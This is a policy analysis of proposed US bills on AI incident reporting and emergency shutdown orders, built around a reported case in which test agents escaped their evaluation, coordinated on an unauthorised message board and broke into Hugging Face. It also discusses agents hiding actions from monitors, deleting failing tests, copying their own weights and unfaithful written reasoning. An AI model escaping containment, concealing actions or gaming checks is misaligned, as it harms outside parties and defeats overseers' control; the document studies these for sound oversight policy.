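If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The company could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, but if it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the recalculated chain would not match the auditor's copy. The fingerprints disclose almost nothing about the log. With a common hash function, each is 32 bytes long, so the auditor would receive less than a kilobyte a day.

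This makes a log tamper-evident, but it can't prevent someone from deleting the data or recover events that the logging program never recorded. A regular "still running" entry would expose periods when somebody had switched the program off.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, their legal problems and their employers' plans, and a logging law would require companies to keep some of that. Companies could reduce the risk by limiting the fullest logs to agents that can act on other systems, and by encrypting users' text and deleting it sooner than the list of actions. But if a company deletes the user's words before an incident is discovered, investigators may be unable to tell whether the user asked for the harmful action. The case for keeping the text is much stronger for an agent with access to a company's servers than for a chatbot that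 can only answer questions.

The industry more often objects that trade secrets could be exposed. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, as saying that the June draft's audits and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Agent logs would contain equally sensitive material, such as a developer's hidden instructions to its model and its customers' source code, although Hedger was not talking about a requirement to keep logs.

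Both House bills partly address his concern. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts the non-public information that companies submit from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the federal law. Neither bill requires companies to hand over their logs routinely, and a logging law wouldn't need to either. Companies could keep their own logs and produce the relevant parts after an incident. The government or an auditor could still leak what it received, but it would hold far less data.

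The security objection is harder to answer. A large store of agent logs would attract thieves because it could contain working passwords and detailed records of successful attacks. Logging software can replace each password with a fingerprint, which still lets investigators see that an agent used the same password twice, but it can't remove the description of an attack without destroying the evidence.

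TechRepublic reports that on 27 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for the agent's activity traces to be released for independent study. Outside researchers could have used them to check OpenAI's account, but full publication might also have given attackers an example to follow. Giving the records to a few trusted investigators would avoid most of that danger, though the public would have to rely on the investigators' judgement.

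### What records showed after the Hugging Face incident

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the incident on 26 August 2026. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, their written reasoning and how they worked together. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

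These findings considerably changed the public understanding of the incident, since early press reports had described a single agent. Investigators could hardly have made such counts without records that linked messages and actions to particular agents. Even one incident can take a lot of work to review. At two minutes per item, one person would need more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of full-time work, to go through 70,000 messages and files.

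Records from the company running the agents can show what the agents sent out, but the company that was attacked is better placed to establish what the agents reached. According to TechRepublic, Hugging Face's initial investigation found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. It found no evidence of changes to the models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts for the public. The strength of that second finding depends on how complete Hugging Face's logs were.

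The bills would not have guaranteed METR any of this material. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured tests, so its duty to preserve records would probably never have applied. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to keep its audit papers, but not the agents' messages.

METR was less certain about why the agents attacked. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. Motive is harder to establish than the number of messages, because part of the evidence is the agents' own written explanations.

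Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can preserve that text. But the model generates this text the same way it generates its other output, and the text may leave out what actually affected the result. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of those cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better or worse, but investigators can't assume that the stated reason is the true one.

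Investigators can test by experiment whether the agents attacked in order to learn about the scoring software. If they did, the same model should attack less often in a copy of the test that openly explains the scoring. To run that comparison, investigators need the model's weights, the original instructions and a record of the agents' tools and permissions. The AI Kill Switch Act expressly requires only the weights to be preserved, and only after an order.

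## Deciding what counts as a dangerous incident and reporting it

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company must report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security, and the department can issue an emergency order only after determining that one has occurred. Most of the definition describes how a system behaves, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But the definition excludes events in tests, so it may not cover the Hugging Face incident.

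### The AI Kill Switch Act's definition

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, any of the following is a covered incident if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
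- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. An AI system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", change its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

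The shutdown item doesn't specify who or what must interfere. It seems to cover both a model that blocks the command and an employee who disconnects the kill switch to keep a profitable service running.

The item on deaths and damage doesn't require a single event. If a medical model recommended the same wrong dose in ten hospitals and one patient died in each, the deaths could count together. The bill doesn't define economic damage, so a company and the government could disagree about whether to include lost sales.

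Concealment counts as an incident however little harm it causes, and it is hard to prove. Suppose an agent deletes a file and leaves the deletion out of the activity summary that a monitoring program reads. The agent may have hidden the deletion deliberately, or it may have left it out along with fifty other details. Proving that a model concealed an intention is harder still, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of its intentions.

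Loss of control is the broadest item because its four examples illustrate the definition but don't limit it. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to fix software that fails a test, and the agent might delete the test instead. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, which is to remove the test failure without fixing the software. Read literally, the bill would cover this incident, although it is closer to an ordinary software bug than to an emergency.

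The example about weights is narrower. A model that gained access to its own weights might copy them to another machine and keep running after its developer shut down the original. The bill covers that access but not theft of the weights by people, even though the developer's kill switch couldn't stop a stolen copy either.

### Harm, behaviour and capability

The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million is based on harm, while the other items are mainly based on behaviour. Harm is easier to verify, but officials who wait for it may act too late. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A reporting law triggered only by harm on that scale would have produced no reports so far.

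How long a harm threshold delays action depends on how the damage grows. If total damage starts at $1 million and doubles every day, it passes $100 million on the eighth day and $1 billion on the eleventh, so raising the threshold tenfold delays action by only three days. If damage instead grows by a steady $20 million a day, it reaches $100 million on the fifth day and $1 billion on the fiftieth, a delay of 45 days.

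Behaviour can give an earlier warning, but with many more false alarms. A company with 30,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day would complete 3 million tasks daily. If agents hid an action or switched off a safety check in one task out of every 100,000, the company would have 30 possible covered incidents a day, or about 11,000 a year. If its monitoring software also wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000, that would add about 3,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of all alarms would be real.

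The FRONTIER Act limits false alarms by attaching a severity condition to one of its behaviour triggers. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, whoever is responsible.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
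- Loss of control of the model.
- Deception by the model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

An agent that left one deletion out of a summary would probably not meet the condition on deception. The drawback is that the developer has to judge how much the risk has increased and has an interest in concluding that the increase is small.

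The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four triggers require no harm. The bill does not define one of them, loss of control. It could mean that the developer can no longer stop the model, or only that the model has gone beyond its permitted limits.

Vague terms can delay a reporting law for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different framework, which uses the phrase "critical safety incident", and compares it with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies have to report still had no settled definition.

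Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act adds triggers based on capability, meaning what a model could do rather than what it has done. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page gives its number as H.R. 9477 and its date of introduction as 25 June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have to report:

- Behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.
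- Theft of weights, credible attempts at theft, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out.
- An ability to give serious help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- An ability, shown without prompting, to speed up or automate AI research in ways that could have serious security implications.
- Near misses, in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented one of these events from causing serious harm.

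The Secretary of Commerce could add other triggers by regulation. The near-miss trigger is useful because safeguards can fail without causing damage. Suppose an agent got into a water company's control system and stopped only because its internet connection failed. A law that covered only harmful incidents would not apply, even though an agent might not be stopped the next time.

Capability triggers can produce the earliest warning, since a developer may discover a dangerous capability before releasing the model. But they are the worst fit for a law about incidents, which happen at a particular time, because a capability lasts as long as the model exists and the next model will probably have it too. If most new frontier models could help with serious cyberattacks, reporting this would become a routine part of launching one.

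The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines incidents even more broadly. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* says that its "adverse AI incidents" include scheming behaviour and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A government programme that gathers data can use a definition that broad, but a company couldn't easily tell when the labour market had eroded enough to require a report.

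A broad definition of a dangerous incident makes more sense for reporting than for emergency orders, because a false alarm does less harm. An unnecessary report takes up some staff time, whereas an unnecessary shutdown cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same definition for both, and tries to prevent overreaction by separately requiring orders to be proportionate.

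### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity because of the models it sells. It is unclear whether the bill covers the company's unreleased model, but that matters less here because another model was also involved. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable prerelease model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market.

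To count as a dangerous incident, the agents' conduct must also match one of the listed items. Roll Call, TechRepublic and Anadolu Agency do not mention the agents resisting a shutdown instruction. The known harm to Hugging Face falls far short of 10 deaths and is hard to value at $100 million. The agents' message board was unauthorised, but that alone doesn't show that they hid it from a monitoring mechanism.

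Loss of control fits best, because OpenAI wanted its models to attack targets inside the test, not to break into another company. OpenAI could object that the bill refers to unintended *goals*, and that its models were pursuing the goal it had given them by means it hadn't foreseen. Anadolu Agency reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw "while pursuing a narrowly defined testing objective". The bill's own examples weaken this objection, because they include changing safety restrictions and subverting monitoring, which, like escaping an isolated test environment, are means rather than final goals.

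The testing exclusion is a much bigger obstacle. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the incident would probably not trigger the emergency power under the bill's current language. TechRepublic and Anadolu Agency say only that it may not qualify.

Whether it matters that the harm left the test environment depends on how the bill treats red-teaming and "other structured testing". The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the event arguably stopped being red-teaming when the agents reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. That phrase must include some tests that don't meet the definition of red-teaming, or it would be redundant. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation remains a structured test even after its containment fails.

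The word "outside" is also ambiguous. The whole incident is excluded if the word refers to where an event began, but if it refers to where each action took place, only the escape is excluded, not the break-in at Hugging Face. Harm to an outsider therefore gives the government a good argument that the bill applies, but a court might have to decide. Broadband Breakfast still listed the question as unresolved on 26 November.

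### Should tests be exempt?

A company that tests for dangerous behaviour has to give its model a chance to misbehave. TechRepublic reports that for the July evaluation, OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests so that researchers could measure the models' maximum capabilities. Suppose another company runs a test 1,000 times and its model hides its actions in 200 runs. If the law did not exclude test results, the company might have to report 200 covered incidents and could face an order to shut the model down. It could avoid both by running fewer or easier tests, but then neither the company nor the government would learn about the problem.

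The argument against the exclusion is that a failure of containment during testing can be more dangerous than one after release, because companies test their newest models before anyone else can use them, sometimes with safeguards turned down. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the July escape "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a press release from Rep. Trahan's office. Companies could also exploit the undefined phrase "other structured testing" by describing a limited trial with real customers as a test.

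The exclusion applies even to deaths. If an agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's equipment, killing 20 patients, a company could argue that this was not a covered incident because it began in a test. The need to test freely is a good reason to exempt misbehaviour that stays inside the test, but it can't justify exempting harm to people outside, who never agreed to take part.

Broadband Breakfast's late-November article on the bill mentions no redraft of the exclusion, though it reports that Lieu is writing a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. An amendment would have to change the text in two places, because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion. CISA probably couldn't solve the problem through its yearly updates. The text directs the agency to update only the definitions of covered entities and covered technologies, although Roll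 Call reports that it would decide which security incidents the bill covers.

The other two House bills have narrower exclusions that the sponsors could borrow.

| Bill | Exclusion for tests | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Every trigger; any structured testing | Probably excluded, though the break-in itself is arguable |
| FRONTIER Act | Only deception, in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Probably reportable as loss of control |
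| AI Incident Reporting Act | Mainly attempts to evade control, under three conditions | Very probably reportable, if Commerce had designated the models |

*Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act as requiring a report whenever a model escapes its test environment. That is a sensible reading of "loss of control", but a developer that could still switch the model off might argue that it had not lost control.

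The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts attempts to evade control from reporting only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would do something similar in production. OpenAI would have struggled to meet all three conditions. It had designed the evaluation to elicit attacks on test targets rather than on Hugging Face, and one of the models was apparently already on sale. The bill's reporting trigger for cyberattack capability has no exemption for testing, so the test results might have been reportable even if nothing had escaped.

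The third condition is difficult to apply because a developer may not know how a model will behave in production until it is deployed. A simpler amendment to the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt a test only while its effects stay on systems whose owners have agreed to take part. The Act would then cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not ordinary red-teaming. It would still exclude an escape from the test environment into another part of the developer's own network, which could be a valuable early warning. The sponsors could make such escapes reportable without making them grounds for an emergency order.

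### Who has to report, and how fast

The proposals also differ in who reports, who receives the report and when it is due.

| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered entity | Secretary of Homeland Security | Covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer of a designated model | Secretary of Commerce | Reportable behaviour, capability, theft or near miss | 7 days after knowing or reasonably believing it occurred; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |
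| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Congressional leaders and committee chairs | Reports that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 48 hours after receiving the report |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Law enforcement | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
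| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside verifier | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer | Commerce Department | Major safety incident | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluator | Commerce Department | "Imminent enumerated risk" | 72 hours after completing the assessment |

A summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the verifier's deadline in the FRONTIER Act. Politico reported the evaluator's deadline in Anthropic's draft, according to CNA, but the official record has no text to check it against. An evaluator might need weeks to complete an assessment, so the 72 hours could begin long after the evaluator first saw signs of danger.

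Existing state laws have similar reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act's June draft gave developers 15 days, as California does. By July, its sponsors had moved to a faster model like New York's.

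When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how many days it allows. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it starts when the company is aware of a covered incident, so a company might claim that it was still working out whether the damage had reached $100 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers haven't reached that conclusion.

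The Hugging Face incident gives an idea of the practical difference. If OpenAI had been under a duty to report and the clock had started on 21 July, when it identified its models as the source, its reports would have been due on these dates:

| Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 24 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 28 July |
| 15 days (AI Kill Switch Act) | 5 August |

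OpenAI disclosed its role publicly before any of these dates. The longer delay was the eight days between the end of the attack on 13 July and the identification of the source. Better monitoring and logs could shorten that period, but a reporting deadline can't, because a company has to discover an incident before it can report it.

Fifteen days is too long, however, for an incident that is still going on. The Secretary of Homeland Security could learn of it sooner from another source, such as the victim or the press, and issue an emergency order, but the company running the model will usually know the most about it. The AI Kill Switch Act has no shorter deadline for urgent cases, unlike the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill.

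### What happens to the reports

Because a quick report is often incomplete, the AI Incident Reporting Act requires developers to send supplements as they learn more. The initial report must describe the event and give the date of discovery, any suspected attacker or failed safeguard, and the possible effects on national security, as far as the developer knows them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports and requires them to specify whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify what the report must contain, though the department could do so by regulation.

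Under Moran's bill, the 48 hours for telling Congress begin when the Commerce Department receives the developer's report. If the developer took its full seven days to report, congressional leaders might not hear about an incident for up to nine days, unless Commerce had set a shorter deadline for urgent cases. Moran's announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, says Congress would be told within 48 hours of events such as evidence that a model can improve itself. But the bill's text would require this only if the report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

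Ten people would receive these notices: the two party leaders in each chamber (in the House, the Speaker and the minority leader) and three committee chairs from each chamber. The senior minority members of those committees would not receive them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports, and members of the public could submit their own through the same confidential channel. An employee could therefore report an escape that their company had not. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but not those from the public. From January 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

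Companies may report less openly if they expect the government to use their reports against them. Moran's bill addresses this by barring the use of a report as court evidence against the developer that filed it. Governments also couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could sue over the incident using independently obtained evidence.

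Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said in the announcement that the bill would give the government "a reliable window" into dangerous models without dictating how companies innovate. The drawback is that officials might learn of a serious safety failure from a company and be unable to use that information to write a rule for that company.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limits on how the government can use a report, so a report could lead directly to an emergency order against the company that filed it. The penalty for failing to report could reach $2 million a day, which gives companies a strong reason to report clear cases. In a doubtful case, however, a company would have an incentive to decide that the event was part of a structured test.

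## Ordering a shutdown: who decides and who can review it

Both main House bills would let a cabinet secretary order a company to restrict a model without a judge's approval. Anthropic's draft would require that approval before the government could suspend a model. Letting an official decide is usually faster, but a judge's review could catch a mistake before anyone loses access to the model.

### Orders by the Secretary of Homeland Security

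Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the director of CISA. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out three steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies.
2. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

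The two officials the Secretary consults can't veto the order. The bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require the Secretary to warn the company, show it the evidence or give it written reasons. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

An order could require the company to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could presumably choose a milder measure, such as slowing the model or disabling one capability. For example, if an agent had hidden some file deletions from a monitoring program, removing agents' access to customers' files would be much easier to justify as proportionate than shutting down the whole service.

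The power to suspend accounts is broader than the bill's title suggests, because it covers accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service, as well as those that pose a risk of another covered incident. After one covered incident, the Secretary might try to have the company suspend a customer for an unrelated breach of its terms. The main protection against this is the proportionality requirement. The bill gives the company, but not the customer, a way to challenge an order.

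The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused, so a company could lose without receiving any reasons.

The company would also have 60 days from the order's date to ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. Courts usually decline to hear a case while the company's request for reconsideration is pending, so a company in a hurry might skip that request. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard of review. Under general administrative law, the judges would decide whether the order was "arbitrary and capricious", mainly by checking whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and explained the decision rationally. They could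 suspend the order during the case if the company was likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

The judges would give the Secretary less leeway on what the law means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The judges would therefore decide for themselves whether an escape from a test counts as a covered incident.

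### Orders by the Secretary of Commerce

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as a "present or impending" one. The possible harm must exceed the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of these ways:

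- It gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people is "impending", although it has the same expected death toll as a certainty of killing 100.

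Orders would come in two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Chance to respond first | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | Yes, through a hearing on the provisional order |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Ordinary court review | None until a final order exists | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

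Before making a written finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment if the department has published methods for one. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

The order must identify the model, describe what creates the danger and set the conditions for lifting the restrictions. It can be narrow. For example, Commerce could block one group of users, or stop a model's agents from reaching outside networks while leaving its chat service running. The Secretary must lift all or part of the order once the conditions are met or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a company that applies to have restrictions lifted.

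A company also has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing. The department must decide the case within 30 days of the request. It must give the company all the information the Secretary relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so if the best evidence came from a spy agency, the Secretary might have to disclose it to the company or do without it.

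Requesting a hearing early can shorten a provisional order, because the order ends seven days after the hearing decision if no final order replaces it. If a company applies on the day it receives the order and the department takes the full 30 days to decide, the order ends on day 37. A company that waits until day 10 to apply could get its decision on day 40 and stay under the order until day 45.

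The weakest part of this procedure is the delay in court review. No court may review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary has issued a final one. If Commerce suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the company might never get an ordinary ruling on whether the suspension was justified. Commerce couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but the company would already have lost six weeks of business.

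Under the bill, courts can at any time hear claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This exception less clearly covers a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions. Such a claim might survive, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required Congress to say so clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. But the company would still have to spend time arguing about whether the court could hear it.

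If a company sues over a final order, the district court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit and apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Commerce must send every order to the relevant congressional committees within three days and publish final orders with secrets redacted.

The FRONTIER Act gives a company much more protection within the department, including access to the evidence and an expiry date for the order, while the AI Kill Switch Act gives it a faster route to court. A law that combined these protections would be better than either bill.

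According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the emergency authority in the SAFE AI Act outline would apply when models "pose a serious and immediate danger". The plan promises "due process", but her office's announcement does not specify a deciding official, time limit or court.

### Orders that need a judge

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the risk would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

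The bigger difference is that Commerce would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The press accounts don't give the details that determine how much this slows the government. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A judge could act within hours if the draft allows such orders, but a suspension could take weeks if the draft requires a full hearing first.

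Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The draft is clearly weaker on emergency powers, since Commerce couldn't act alone. Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the draft gives the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Straits Times. That is accurate, but it doesn't address the objection that the government might get its order too late.

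Anthropic also has a direct interest in having a judge involved, because in 2026 the executive branch barred it from the Pentagon and, in June, made it suspend its most advanced models. That interest doesn't make the argument for involving a judge wrong.

Anthropic's position may be changing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an outline of possible legislation that includes government authority to block models that officials deem unsafe. The article doesn't mention a requirement for a judge's approval, but a short outline could easily omit one.

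The courts' role in the Senate draft is uncertain. Stan described a government power to block a model's release, which the company could then challenge in federal court. That would resemble the House bills. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that negotiators were debating whether to involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model. That could mean courts approve the block in advance, review it afterwards or both. The commerce secretary might also get the power to send government auditors to test companies' products, which would help the department collect evidence before acting.

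The senators had not agreed on how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). A headline from the market-news service Newsquawk (2026), relaying the political news outlet Punchbowl, said the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The headline didn't specify whether those disagreements concerned the courts.

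The table compares the three proposals with the most detailed procedures.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk above the harm threshold, from a listed cause |
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in D.C., at Commerce's request |
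| Whom they consult | Commerce and national intelligence | Under Secretary for AI Security | Not reported |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Not reported |
| When a court is involved | After the order | After a final order | Before the suspension |

### An invented emergency

Alder, the invented company that sells access to a closed model, earned $2 billion from it last year. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its outside evaluator tells the government that agents running on Alder's model have broken into the control systems of several water companies. Nobody has been hurt yet. Alder believes it has the problem under control and refuses to suspend the agents.

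In a hypothetical case, officials take six hours to check the report and consult each other. If they need a court order, they take another 12 hours to prepare the evidence, and the judge takes six hours to rule.

| Time | Official's order | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The evaluator's report arrives | The evaluator's report arrives |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | The Secretary signs; Alder must suspend the agents | Commerce decides to go to court |
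| Tuesday, 3 a.m. | Order in force | Commerce files its request |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Order in force | The judge rules; if the judge approves, Alder must suspend the agents |

The official's order saves 18 hours. If the agents break into another water company every two hours, that is nine fewer break-ins.

Slow reporting could delay a shutdown more than waiting for a judge would. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft give an outside evaluator 72 hours to report, four times as long as the delay avoided here by having an official order the shutdown instead of a judge.

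Now suppose the alarm was false because the evaluator didn't know that the water companies had hired one of Alder's customers to test their security. If the judge hears both sides, Alder's lawyers can show the contract on Tuesday morning, before Alder suspends anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder would normally get a chance to explain before the order, but the Secretary could skip that step because the danger looked urgent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Alder would have no right to be heard before the order.

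A sensible official would lift the order on seeing the contract, but the FRONTIER Act allows 14 days to answer a request to lift it, and the AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary refuse by not responding. Alder earns about $5.5 million a day from the model, so if the order stopped the whole service, a mistake would cost it about $77 million in revenue over 14 days, or about $247 million over 45 days. Customers who depend on the model would also lose money.

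A simple formula helps to compare the two designs. An official's order does better when

*p × D > (1 − p) × q × E*

Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *D* is the extra harm caused by waiting for a court, *E* is the cost of a mistaken shutdown, and *q* is the chance that a judge would catch the mistake beforehand. Suppose a mistake costs $100 million and a judge would catch half of all mistakes. If waiting would cause $200 million in harm, the official's order is better when the danger is more than 20% likely to be real. If waiting would cause only $10 million in harm, the threshold rises to about 83%.

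The argument for letting an official act alone is therefore strong when harm spreads quickly, but weak when a model is only suspected of being dangerous and no harm has begun. The formula puts a price on deaths, assumes that officials can estimate the probability honestly, and leaves out deliberate misuse.

A mixed system could keep most of the speed and still involve a judge early. An official could suspend a model for 72 hours, and the suspension would then lapse unless a judge extended it. US law already has a similar process for emergency national-security wiretaps. The Attorney General can approve surveillance at once but must apply to a court within seven days. In Alder's case, the agents would stop on Monday afternoon, and a judge would have to rule by Thursday afternoon to extend the suspension.

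Two proposals outside Congress come close to this. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the government an emergency power "subject to prompt judicial review" when a threat outpaces existing safety standards. California's administration recommended a similar state power in November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A state order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which is a stricter test than the AI Kill Switch Act's proportionality requirement.

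### Political misuse

An official who can stop a company's main product has power over that company even without issuing an order. A secretary could mention a possible suspension while asking the company to change a policy or drop a lawsuit. The company might give in because even a brief shutdown would drive customers to its competitors.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest recent example, although it involved a different power from a shutdown order. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and business partners began to reconsider their contracts. Anthropic argued that the designation violated procurement law and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In March, US District Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which protects one side while a case continues, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A second case was then under way in a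 D.C. court.

Anthropic got relief within weeks, so review after the fact can work, although the company had already suffered some damage by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with the same complaint about a provisional order would first have to persuade a judge that the constitutional exception allowed the court to hear the case.

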